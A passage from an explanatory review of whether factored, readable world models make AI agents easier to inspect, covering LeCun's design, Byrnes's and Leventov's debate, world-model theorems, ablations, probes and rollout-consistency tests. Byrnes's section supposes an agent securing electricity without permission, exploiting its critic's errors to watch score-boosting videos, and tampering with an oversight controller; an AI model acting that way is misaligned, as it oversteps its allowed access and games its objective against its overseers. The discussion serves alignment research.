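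OPINE-World's programs show that readable world models can work in small games, but in those games the agent could test each program against an exact record. Ruthenis wants a readable model of the real world. He concedes that a process strong enough to produce one might itself be dangerous, and says this could lead him to end the project early.

### Whether the readable states produce the actions

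Vendrov's best argument, made in reply to criticism, is that when an agent plans explicitly, there is a clear explanation of why it took an action: it predicted that the action would lead to a particular low-cost state. A probe on a monolithic network can find a forecast, but it takes further work to show that the forecast affected what the network did. In a planning agent, the designers built in the connection between forecast and action.

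He attached the condition that the model and actor stay separate through training, and noted that LeCun assumes this without defending it. Some designs also break this condition. LeCun's reactive mode bypasses the world model entirely, and DreamerV3 chooses actions without using its imagined futures. Even during planning, the critic may respond to values in the latent state other than those the engineer is viewing.

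A commenter on Byrnes (2023), *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argued that the actor and the critic will probably each learn a specialised world model of their own, and that information about values and plans can easily leak into the official world model. He suggested ignoring the labels and looking only at the architecture and the training.

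Byrnes thought that went too far. He replied that each module may be a mess of a trillion uninterpretable numbers, but it still matters that there are two of them and that people know where each one is stored, what role it plays and what updates it. This benefit is more modest than being able to read the agent's plans, but it is more certain. An engineer who can't read the critic can still retrain it, replace it or compare its scores with later costs without changing the world model.

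### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Vendrov expected most safety-relevant properties to emerge from the interaction between modules, even if every module is faithful and readable. The world model supplies most of the intelligence and is optimized only for accuracy, while the drives in the cost module are fairly simple, so inspecting either one alone doesn't show how the agent will behave in a new situation. He compared the problem to self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and debug each component separately, but they need enormous amounts of testing to check how the components interact with each other and the road.

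This limits the original argument but doesn't refute it. Reading a plan lets someone judge that plan, but not predict which plans the agent will make next month. Vendrov concluded that safety would depend heavily on how much power the people who deploy the agent give it, how long they let it plan and how well they check. He expected those checks to get expensive, citing a rule of thumb that each extra nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) costs ten times as much.

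#### Byrnes on the cost module and the critic

Byrnes's 2023 post is the most detailed criticism of LeCun's safety claims. In the failure that worries him most, each module does its job, and together the world model, planner and critic produce a plan that kills people.

Byrnes starts with drives that LeCun suggests for the hard-wired cost, among them hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent can achieve almost any goal better if it stays switched on, controls resources and prevents others from changing the goal. The tendency of agents with different goals to seek these same things is known as instrumental convergence. If "hunger" means a low battery, and the world model predicts that people may not recharge the robot, then a plan to secure electricity without their permission has a lower predicted cost than waiting for them. Byrnes argues that deleting these drives wouldn't solve the problem,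 because curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all, and useful aims such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentive.

LeCun also mentions social drives, such as a cost for seeing humans in pain. His paper doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes proposes a plausible method. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings. Engineers then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

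This creates two separate generalisation problems. First, the frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated. Byrnes imagines people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, thanking the AI for keeping it running, a scene that might get top scores for joy, company and praise. Second, the trainable critic has to estimate the future cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. It learns only from costs the agent has already experienced, so even a perfect cost module wouldn't solve this second problem. Nor would a perfect critic solve the first, because it would accurately predict whatever scores a bad cost module gave.

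The planner's search makes both problems worse. Suppose 1,000 possible plans all deserve a score of 10, where lower is better, and the critic scores 999 of them correctly but gives the last one 0. A planner that looks for the lowest score will pick the misjudged plan every time, whereas an agent choosing at random would pick it once in a thousand times. This is model exploitation, which researchers have also measured in working planners. Byrnes describes the agent as its own adversary. It might discover that certain textures in a video of happy people push the frozen network's score far above normal, and start producing such videos to watch on a loop. A more inventive planner also considers stranger plans, on which the critic's errors are likely to be larger.

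Whether reading the plan helps depends on where the error is. If the critic is wrong and the world model is right, the forecast shows a robot staring at strange videos, and a person can refuse the plan. If the world model is wrong, the critic rates the forecast well and it looks fine to the person too.

Byrnes sees some promise in an obvious remedy, penalizing unfamiliar plans, but simple versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. In a footnote, he mentions a better remedy, which is to interpret the trained critic. If people could do this well enough, they could compare the agent's motivations with what its designers intended, even if the cost module were flawed. So for Byrnes, interpretability might solve the problem, but separating the modules doesn't make the critic interpretable.

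A reader objected that the cost module receives latent states, not raw video. Byrnes replied that both generalisation problems remain, although the one in the frozen network might become milder. Labelling also gets harder, because people have to rate the vectors the AI uses to represent a scene. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost never to change, but the world model keeps learning, so the meaning of its latent states can drift. A fixed formula that once responded to pain could then respond to something else.

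#### Leventov's reply

Roman Leventov answered by proposing more modules in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), where H-JEPA is LeCun's name for his layered world model. An "Altruism Controller" would record how much the social and the self-interested cost terms usually contribute to plans in each context. For example, saving battery power might normally dominate when the robot plans an arm movement, and people's happiness might dominate when it plans a day. If self-interest influenced a day's plan unusually strongly, the controller would trigger fresh planning at a higher level or have the configurator adjust the actor.

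To address the generalisation problems, he proposed extra critics that judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science, game theory and other disciplines. He acknowledged that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. He also noted that people disagree about ethics and much else, and he wasn't sure that a critic could learn such disciplines by imitation. He added that other practical approaches to alignment offer no proof of safety either.

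Byrnes responded that he would have no idea what code to write even if one person's opinion settled every disagreement about ethics or philosophy. The extra critics also seem to have the problem they are meant to solve. They are learned modules, and a planner that has to satisfy ten critics will search for plans that all ten rate too highly. Such plans are harder to find than plans that a single critic rates too highly, provided the ten critics don't share the same errors.

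Leventov also suggested dealing with drifting latent states by having the world model learn slowly enough for the cost module, the critics and people's understanding to keep pace. Its higher, more abstract levels might change little over any five-year period. A robot under that rule could still learn how a heavier box moves, but it might have to keep using a mistaken abstract concept for years.

### What a capable agent must have learned

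Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, whatever its architecture. This includes monolithic agents, which we have so far assumed may have no world model to read.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can reach each one from any other. Each transition from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$ has its own fixed probability $p$. The agent sees the state in full and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. It receives goals with up to $n$ steps in a set order, including either-or goals. For each goal, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance, so $\delta$ limits how far it can fall short.

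The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose a firm push lands the box on the mark with probability 0.7, and the robot gets an either-or goal: make ten such pushes of which at most $k$ succeed, or make ten of which more than $k$ succeed. Its first move commits it to one side. With $k = 6$, "more than" wins about 65% of the time, and with $k = 7$ only about 38%. A competent robot therefore switches sides between 6 and 7, which tells an observer that the push works roughly seven times in ten. The observer never has to look inside the robot. Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimate $\hat p$ for each transition in the environment, and the error is limited by

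$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}.$$

For the push, with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.22 when $n = 11$ and 0.07 when $n = 101$. An agent that handles longer goals must have a more accurate model.

The guarantee is weakest for rare accidents, which matter most for safety. For an accident with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at $n = 101$ is still about 0.005, five times the probability, so an agent could satisfy the theorem without having learned that the accident can happen. Richens and colleagues also showed that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because it may be impossible to infer anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

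They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

#### What this changes for monolithic agents

If the theorem applies to a monolithic agent, the agent has a world model, so lacking one is not a good objection to it. Richens and colleagues conclude that designers can't avoid the difficulty of learning a model by leaving it out of the architecture, which is a point in favour of building one explicitly. They also conclude that auditors might extract a model from a black-box agent and use it to check the agent's plans.

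But the theorem doesn't establish where in the network the model is or whether the agent plans with it, and Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the model exists. The recovered probabilities describe the environment and may not match the agent's own beliefs about it. Recovering those beliefs requires assuming that the agent acts nearly optimally given those beliefs.

The auditor also needs a list of states before asking any questions, and nobody has one for a robot with cameras. The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of states. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives it as on the order of $n|A||S|^2$, for $|A|$ actions and $|S|$ states. With 20 states, 5 actions and $n = 50$, that is about 100,000 questions. Increasing the number of states to a million would raise it to about 250 trillion.

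Later papers relax the theorem's assumptions and show that a "model" in this sense may contain very little. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. Cifuentes points out that the test goals in the proof demand very little, since the agent needs only the arithmetic of a single transition to make its first choice well and can move at random after that. When the goals refer to observations instead of true states, an agent that sees nothing useful can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

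Nayebi assumes that an agent is competent on average, rather than on every goal, and finds that what the agent must represent depends on the tasks used to test it. If the tasks fall into separate blocks, the agent's memory has to keep the distinctions that matter in each block. Nayebi calls this informational modularity, but the network doesn't have to store those distinctions in separate parts.

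A warehouse robot that only pushes boxes to a mark may not be general enough for any of this to apply. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies policies that are optimal for a single reward and notes that they don't contain full information about their environment. Even broad agents can be more reliable in some parts of an environment than in others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that no agent of the kind they study can stay close to optimal on arbitrarily long goals unless it is perfect, and they certify an agent's model one transition at a time. In a maze, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The certification needs the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate,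 so it works best where people already understand the environment.

The theorem is also a problem for factored agents, because it applies to whatever chooses the actions. If LeCun's reactive policy becomes good at many multi-step goals, it must encode its own world model, separate from the world-model module. The critic may contain another. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which researchers can recover an environment's dynamics from an agent's Q-values, its estimates of the future reward from each action. These results support the commenter's expectation that the actor and critic would have their own world models.

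In a small environment, an engineer could test for this by inferring forecasts from the agent's choices and comparing them with the output of the labelled world model. If they differ, the agent is either planning badly with that model's forecasts or acting on different ones.

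## Experiments that add or remove modules

The simplest way to find out what a module contributes is to remove it and run the agent again, which researchers call an ablation. If the score halves without the world model, the planner relied on something from that module, though not necessarily its forecasts. An ablation can therefore show that a module matters without showing that it does what its name suggests. Most of the experiments below measure scores, and only a few test whether people understand the agent any better.

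### A planner made of prompted modules

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, built the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP) by prompting one language model, GPT-4, to play six roles. Earlier work had found that language models often planned routes between rooms that had no connecting door, yet correctly identified the same routes as invalid when asked about them separately. A module that only checks moves might therefore catch mistakes that the model makes while planning.

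| Module | What it does | Closest standard part |
|---|---|---|
| TaskDecomposer | Sets an intermediate goal | Planner |
| Actor | Proposes moves | Actor |
| Monitor | Rejects moves that break the rules and explains why | Checking critic |
| Predictor | Predicts the state after a move | World model |
| Evaluator | Estimates how many steps remain to the goal | Value critic |
| Orchestrator | Decides whether the plan has reached a goal | None |

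MAP has no perception module, because the task arrives as text. At each step the Actor proposes two moves and the Monitor checks them against the rules. If a move is invalid, the Monitor sends back an explanation and the Actor tries again. The Predictor predicts the state that each valid move leads to, and the Actor and Monitor repeat their loop from that state. After two moves, the Evaluator scores the resulting states, and MAP adds the first move of the best branch to its plan. It finishes the whole plan before acting, so it never has an observation to compare with a prediction.

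The main test was a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Numbers replace the disks and three lists replace the pegs. A player may move only the last number in a list, and only to a list whose numbers are all smaller. For example, if list A holds 0 and 1 and list B holds 2, the Monitor should reject a move of the 1 to list B.

On puzzles with three disks, MAP solved 74% and made no invalid moves. GPT-4 solved 11% when asked directly, 46% after seeing two worked examples and 42% when the examples also spelled out the reasoning. On four disks, MAP solved 24% and no other method solved more than 5%. Mondal and colleagues then removed parts of MAP and ran the three-disk puzzles again:

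| Version | Puzzles solved | Invalid moves |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAP | 74% | 0% |
| Without the TaskDecomposer | 50% | 0% |
| Without tree search | 32% | 0% |
| Without the Monitor | 27% | 31% |

Removing the Monitor gave the most informative result. The score fell and the specific error that the Monitor is labelled as preventing came back, which is better evidence that the module is faithful to its label than a lower score alone. The table has no row for removing the world model, the Predictor. Without tree search, MAP stops looking ahead, but it still needs the Predictor to track where its moves have led.

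The TaskDecomposer's prompt also contained a known strategy for the puzzle. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same strategy along with the worked reasoning, its score rose from 42% to 50%, so the strategy explains only a small part of MAP's lead. MAP uses a lot of computation, though, making about 43 calls to the language model per puzzle and reading roughly 50,000 tokens (pieces of text).

Mondal and colleagues also tested route-finding between rooms. MAP found 95% of the shortest four-step routes, compared with 47% for the best of the simpler prompts. MAP used no tree search, Predictor or TaskDecomposer on this task, so most of the gain probably came from the loop between Actor and Monitor. In a different route-finding task, where the researchers changed the rewards partway through, MAP solved 48% of the problems, compared with 54% for two of the simpler prompts. That task had only 13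 problems, so each one is worth about eight percentage points.

The study also has some evidence on inspection. Mondal and colleagues read the logs of the six puzzles that MAP failed in one run and traced every failure to particular modules. The TaskDecomposer had set a bad subgoal in two of them, the Actor and the Evaluator had each made mistakes in all six, and the other three modules had made no errors. Supporters of factored agents hope for this kind of diagnosis, although Mondal and colleagues had built the system and could work out the correct move at every step.

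The researchers later published the work in *Nature Communications* as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* (2025). The experiments used versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024, which are far weaker than current models. A stronger model might check its own moves while planning and gain much less from a separate Monitor.

### Text, code and replay checks

A more recent ablation used stronger models. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested agents on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which OPINE-World's agent wrote its world model as a program. His own earlier agent had combined several mechanisms, and he wanted to know which of them mattered. He compared four variants, each adding something to the one before:

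- The **textual** variant keeps a written description of how the game works.
- The **executable** variant must also maintain a program that simulates the game, along with code for planning.
- The **simplification** variant also receives regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules.
- The **verification** variant must also fit its program into a fixed template and reproduce every recorded screen exactly. It receives ready-made tools for finding mismatches.

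In every variant, one coding agent does all the work and can write and run Python. The agent in the textual variant can therefore write quick scripts, but it doesn't have to maintain a simulator. Rodionov ran each variant with two OpenAI models at two levels of reasoning effort. The score combines how many levels the agent completes with how few actions it needs compared with people new to the game.

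| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification | Token cost, verification ÷ textual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 | 1.82 |
| gpt-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 | 2.09 |
| gpt-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 | 3.25 |
| gpt-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 | 3.26 |

Requiring an executable world model helped in only one of the four settings. With gpt-5.5 at high effort, it lowered the score by nearly eight points, and Rodionov suggests that maintaining the simulator took effort away from playing the game. The simplification prompts helped in three settings but hurt the weakest one, perhaps because the agent was reorganising a model it hadn't yet got right.

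The verification variant scored highest in all four settings, sometimes by a small margin. Rodionov ran each variant once per game in each setting, so a single bad run can matter. With gpt-5.5 at xhigh effort, the verification variant scored 4.76 on a game where the textual variant scored 90.56. That game alone shifts the 25-game average by 3.4 points, more than the 2.3 points separating the two variants. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the verification variant's lead in all four settings. If the variants were equally good and the settings independent, a variant picked in advance would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming first in all four.

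It's harder to tell which part of the verification variant helped, because the template, the tools and the replay requirement were added together. Rodionov also didn't test verification without the simplification prompts. The choice of model mattered more than any of these mechanisms. Averaged over the four variants, the score rose from 34 in the weakest setting to 73 in the strongest, while the best and worst variants within a setting differed by at most 15 points.

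In a follow-up with the newer gpt-5.6-sol, the verification variant scored 98.97 at xhigh effort and the textual variant scored 92.34. At maximum effort the scores were 98.77 and 95.97, and both variants completed all 183 levels. The textual variant used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline and less than a third of the tokens the verification variant used. A strong enough model could therefore finish these games without a required simulator or replay check. But OpenAI released gpt-5.6-sol after the games became public, so the model may have seen them in training, and Rodionov didn't test it on unseen games.

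These results also help interpret OPINE-World's score of 84.3% with GPT-5.5, which its designers compared with GPT-5.5's score alone. Rodionov's textual variant, which doesn't require a simulator, reached 72.5 with the same model. The two setups differ too much for a precise comparison, but much of OPINE-World's gain may have come from tools and a lasting workspace rather than from writing the world model as a program.

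The verification variant's workspace contained a simple deviation detector, a tool that predicts the next screen, takes one action and abandons the plan if the real screen differs. None of the prompts mentioned it, so the experiment tests checks against past play rather than checks during play.

The experiment also does not compare a factored agent with a monolithic one, because even the simplest variant keeps an explicit, readable world model. An inspector is choosing between a written description and a program. The description is quick to read, but nobody can run it to check whether it matches the record, while a program that reproduces every past screen has at least passed that check.

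### World models fitted to past behaviour

Adding a world model can also make an agent worse. In *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Song and Cai (2027) tested language-model agents on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment. An agent without a world model completed 41.8% of the tasks. Adding one that predicted from recorded sequences of events lowered this to 37.3%, and four other world models without causal structure also lowered the completion rate.

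Song and Cai argue that such models learn what tends to follow an action, whereas a planner needs to know what the action will cause. Suppose the warehouse robot learns from records of human operators, who can feel how heavy a box is and mostly use the firm push on heavy ones. A firm push moves a heavy box 40 cm and a light one 70 cm, and nine in ten recorded firm pushes were on heavy boxes. A model fitted to those records predicts an average of

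$$0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 70 = 43 \text{ cm}.$$

The robot can't sense weight, so it may use the firm push on any box. If half the boxes are light, they will move 55 cm on average. The model's forecast is 12 cm too low, and more records from the same operators won't correct this because the model already fits them perfectly.

In general, the problem arises when something the model can't see affects both the choice of action and the result. The probability of a next state $x'$ among the recorded cases of action $a$ then differs from its probability when the agent itself decides to take $a$:

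$$P(x' \mid x, a) \neq P(x' \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a)).$$

Song and Cai prove that the model's expected squared error, when the agent acts, is at least the square of the gap between the two averages. In the warehouse, this minimum is $12^2 = 144$ square centimetres. There would be no gap if the operators had chosen their pushes at random, because weight would not have affected the choice. If several modules depend on one another, the error can also spread from one module's forecast to the next, and may grow as it spreads.

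As Song and Cai strengthened the hidden factor in a simulation, the ordinary model's squared error rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model given the true causal structure stayed near 0.040. The simulation was built to contain the problem, so it confirms the mathematics but gives little evidence of how often real agents run into it.

CausalCompose treats an agent's tools as modules, such as the payment and delivery services of an online shop. It records how an action in one module changes another and looks for links where the same response repeatedly follows after a consistent delay. The guarantee for this step limits how many true links the method misses, but not how many false ones it adds. Before the agent acts, CausalCompose checks that the action's prerequisites are in place and predicts its effects, and the agent revises the action if there is a problem. Afterwards, CausalCompose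 compares the prediction with the result, and the agent considers any difference in its next decision.

| Tasks completed | Household tasks | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| World model fitted to recorded sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| World model with the true causal structure | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| CausalCompose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

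CausalCompose came first in all three environments, but it also checks proposed actions, so the better world model may explain only part of its lead. Song and Cai report these results without confidence intervals, and they describe such results as diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings. Several of the retail scores are exact multiples of 1/21. If the test had only 21 tasks, the gap between the last two rows in the retail column would be about half a task.

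An agent given the true causal structure did little better on the household tasks than one with no world model. In another test, highlighting the current goal in the prompt raised such an agent's success rate from 45% to 75%, with no change to the causal structure it received. The agent already had correct information but wasn't using it well, so the module met only one of the two conditions for being faithful.

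### The Pong shortcut

The best-known case of a readable module exposing a fault comes from Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that must convert everything they see into named concepts before choosing an action. A perception module lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size, and fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distance. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can follow.

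When Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree for their Pong agent, they found that the agent mostly ignored the ball and positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle. The opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball with a slight delay, and their heights are more than 99% correlated, so this shortcut works almost as well as watching the ball.

Conventional monolithic agents had the same problem. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's choice, hadn't revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play, but couldn't show what the network used each object for.

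The named concepts also made the fault easy to fix. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, which learned to play both versions of the game. The researchers gave their agents some guidance about which concepts and rewards to use, and the agents scored at least as well as the conventional ones across nine Atari games.

The factored agent learned the shortcut too, but the researchers found it because they could read both the concepts and the rule that turned them into actions. If they had kept the neural network instead of that rule, they would have known that the agent could see both the ball and the opponent's paddle, but would have needed further tests to learn which one it relied on. The agent consults no world model or critic while playing, so this success is evidence for readable perception and a readable policy, but not for the full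 design.

A perception module that names every object correctly is also hard to build. Delfosse and colleagues read the objects almost perfectly from the game's memory instead of detecting them in the picture. When they added errors, including a 5% chance of missing an object, versions of the agent that kept the neural network did noticeably worse in only one of the nine games. With a warehouse camera there is no game memory to read, so someone would have to label images to teach the concepts. Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Limited to No Human Labels*, reduced that work to 500 labels or fewer in each of three environments. People still have to choose the concepts, and an agent can't report a hazard for which it has no concept.

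#### Simpler games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar shortcuts in 17 Atari games. They changed the games in ways that should make them easier, or at least no harder. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. An agent that has learned to cross roads should do this easily, so a lower score suggests that it learned something else.

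Every type of agent got worse overall. The concept-based agents with decision trees had the smallest drop, about 20%. Colour changes, which the conventional agents often handled badly, had little effect on them, but many gameplay changes still hurt them. By contrast, people who had practised the original games did better on 13 of the 15 altered games that Blüml and colleagues gave them.

IMPALA, a monolithic agent, lost more than half its score on most of the 15 games in the human comparison, but its average over the full set of altered games stayed above the level of expert human players. So readable concepts seem to help an agent cope with changes, but a strong monolithic agent can still score highly.

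### Whether people find more faults

Delfosse and colleagues are experts, and they designed the agents they inspected. It's less clear whether other people find more faults in a factored agent, or find them faster. There doesn't appear to be a controlled study comparing how well people find similar faults in factored and monolithic agents. The closest evidence comes from a group at Oregon State University that studied an agent playing a strategy game.

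*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent for a game in which two players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march along two lanes to attack the enemy's bases. The agent uses a learned world model to predict the next state, another component to pick out promising actions and a value critic to estimate the chance of winning. The states consist of quantities that players understand, such as the health of a base or the number of soldiers in a lane. Five of the people who built the system spent about four hours checking its search trees for mistakes, concentrating on games it had lost and on moments just before its estimated chance of winning fell sharply.

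Lam and colleagues found that the agent had predicted several things the game's rules make impossible. In one prediction, a badly damaged base regained health, although damage in this game is permanent. In another, the enemy had a type of soldier that none of its buildings could produce. The agent also predicted different numbers of soldiers in one lane for two plans that only affected the other lane. Each mistake pointed to a problem in the world model and suggested what further training it needed. The researchers think the error about base health came from a lack of training examples with badly damaged bases, because the agent was usually winning by late in its training.

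Anyone who knew the rules could spot these errors, even if they played no better than the agent. Errors in the value critic are harder to recognise this way, because the rules don't give the correct chance of winning. The value critic and the component that picks out actions also used the same learned function, so an error in that function could make the agent overlook a good action and misjudge the ones it did consider.

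Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran a controlled experiment with people who knew this kind of game. One group followed a structured review adapted from US Army debriefings, noting for each decision what should have happened, what did happen and why. On average, they were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault as people without the procedure. Both groups saw the same factored agent and the same full explanation of its reasoning, so the experiment measures the benefit of the procedure, not of the modules. It suggests that readable modules are of limited use to people without a method for going through them.

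Dodge, Khanna and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison in earlier qualitative work, which compared explanations from an agent with a world model and one without. The world model's explanations let participants show that some of the agent's predictions were false, but the researchers didn't measure whether participants found more faults overall.

A direct comparison would be hard to set up. The two agents would need to play about equally well, or people might find more faults in one because it has more. Researchers would also need to give both agents the same fault, for instance by removing all examples of badly damaged bases from their training. Even then, it isn't obvious what should count as finding the fault in the monolithic agent, which has no labelled world model to trace it to. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*,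 were still proposing settings and benchmarks for this kind of diagnosis.

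## Tests of whether the world model predicts the world

An agent can score well with a world model that is wrong about much of the world, so researchers also compare the model's forecasts with what happens. MuZero was an early case, designed on the idea that a world model only has to be right about things that affect the agent's choices. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) gives this idea some mathematical support by showing that, under a smoothness assumption, training much like MuZero's also makes the model better at evaluating the policy that collected its data. But a planner has to evaluate actions that this policy would rarely take.

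He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well MuZero's world model predicts the results of actions the agent is unlikely to choose. They trained 80 agents on two simple control tasks and the game Breakout, then compared the model's predicted reward for sequences of actions with the actual reward. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also let the agent search with the world model alone, without the learned policy that normally suggests moves or the value network that scores positions. This search worked to some extent in one control task and failed completely in the other and in Breakout. They concluded that the policy normally keeps the search close to familiar moves, where the model is more accurate.

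### Reading the state with probes

Researchers can use a probe to try to recover a ball's predicted position from MuZero's model, since they can't look it up directly. They record a network's internal state and the ball's true position on thousands of frames, train the probe to predict the position from the state, and test it on new frames. They often report the result as $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

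Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models for Atari games. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens, while DIAMOND generates the next frame as a picture. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, linear probes gave these values of $R^2$:

| Probe reads from | Ball, horizontal | Ball, height | Paddle | Score |
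|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the score from the raw pixels, so finding them inside the models proves little. The ball is a better test, because the probe can't read its position from the pixels. The ball's height was noticeably harder to read than its horizontal position in both models. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the probes read the ball's position with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95.

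Most of this information in IRIS comes from perception. A probe for the ball's horizontal position scored 0.83 on the component that turns frames into tokens, and only 0.85 on the component that predicts the next tokens. A probe on a single frame tests whether a model encodes where the ball is, which is much easier than predicting where it will go.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To check for this, Zhang shifted IRIS's internal state along the direction that the probe associated with the ball or the paddle. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, which is some evidence that the model uses the information. However, Zhang measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. A large enough shift in an unrelated direction might have disrupted the predictions too. Zhang also reported results for only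 one layer of one model.

IRIS and DIAMOND turn their predictions into images, so people can look at them. Models built on LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), such as LeWorldModel, have no decoder to do this. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) points out that if a decoder or language model is added afterwards, a convincing image or description may come from what the added part has learned and not from the model under study. Liu instead sorted the latent vectors of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, into a small set of symbols without labels. Different kinds of action produced different mixtures of symbols, but a symbol carried at most 0.117 bits of information about the kind of action, so a person can learn very little about the action from one symbol.

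Movement is harder to read from a model's latent states than position. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) measures both in a simple navigation task. In an existing model, Sub-JEPA, a linear probe's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.907 for position but only 0.674 for the change in position from one step to the next. A model trained with an extra objective on differences between latent states reached 0.998 for position and 0.992 for change. Planning depends on these changes, but the test applies the probe to pairs of real observations, while a planner has to work from predicted ones.

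### Latent rollout consistency

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested the predictions themselves. They call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. The first is that predicting the next latent state gives the same result as taking the action and encoding the new observation:

$$f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}.$$

The second is that the latent state preserves the whole physical state $s$, so two moments can share a latent state only if they are physically the same:

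$$z_t = z'_{t'} \;\Rightarrow\; s_t = s'_{t'}.$$

The second condition rules out the shortcut in which the perception module maps every image to the same vector. It is also strict enough that MuZero's model can fail it by leaving out details that don't affect the score. A faithful module also needs the rest of the agent to rely on its predictions, and neither condition requires this.

To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduced latent rollout consistency, or LRC. The model receives the start of a recorded run and the actions that followed, and predicts $H$ steps ahead by feeding each prediction back in. The score compares the predicted latent state with the one that perception computes from the real observations:

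$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H).$$

This is the comparison used to calculate a deviation, made over 1,000 runs and put on a common scale, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than predicting the average latent state. To check that the score reflects physical accuracy, the predictions were also translated into physical quantities with probes, and the two measures largely agreed (rank correlation 0.81).

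DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel were tested on three simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, swinging up a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). One version of each model received the exact physical state, and another received camera images.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models solved its task by faithfully modelling the environment, but their results suggest that this is too strong for the versions given the exact state. On CartPole, the exact-state version of LeWorldModel had a consistency of 99.9% at 30 steps and earned 757 points out of about 1,000. The conclusion fits the image versions better. Ten steps ahead on CartPole, TD-MPC2's consistency was 97.4% with the exact state and 29.6% with images, yet it solved the task either way. With images, LeWorldModel had a consistency of 96.7% at ten steps but earned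 only 151 points, probably because swinging up the pole requires planning much further ahead.

Images are difficult partly because one picture doesn't show how fast a pole is turning. Probes read velocities much less accurately from the image versions than from the others. Supplying the true velocities at the start of each forecast raised TD-MPC2's consistency at ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8% but hardly changed its reward. This suggests the controller didn't depend on those forecasts, since such a large improvement should otherwise have helped it.

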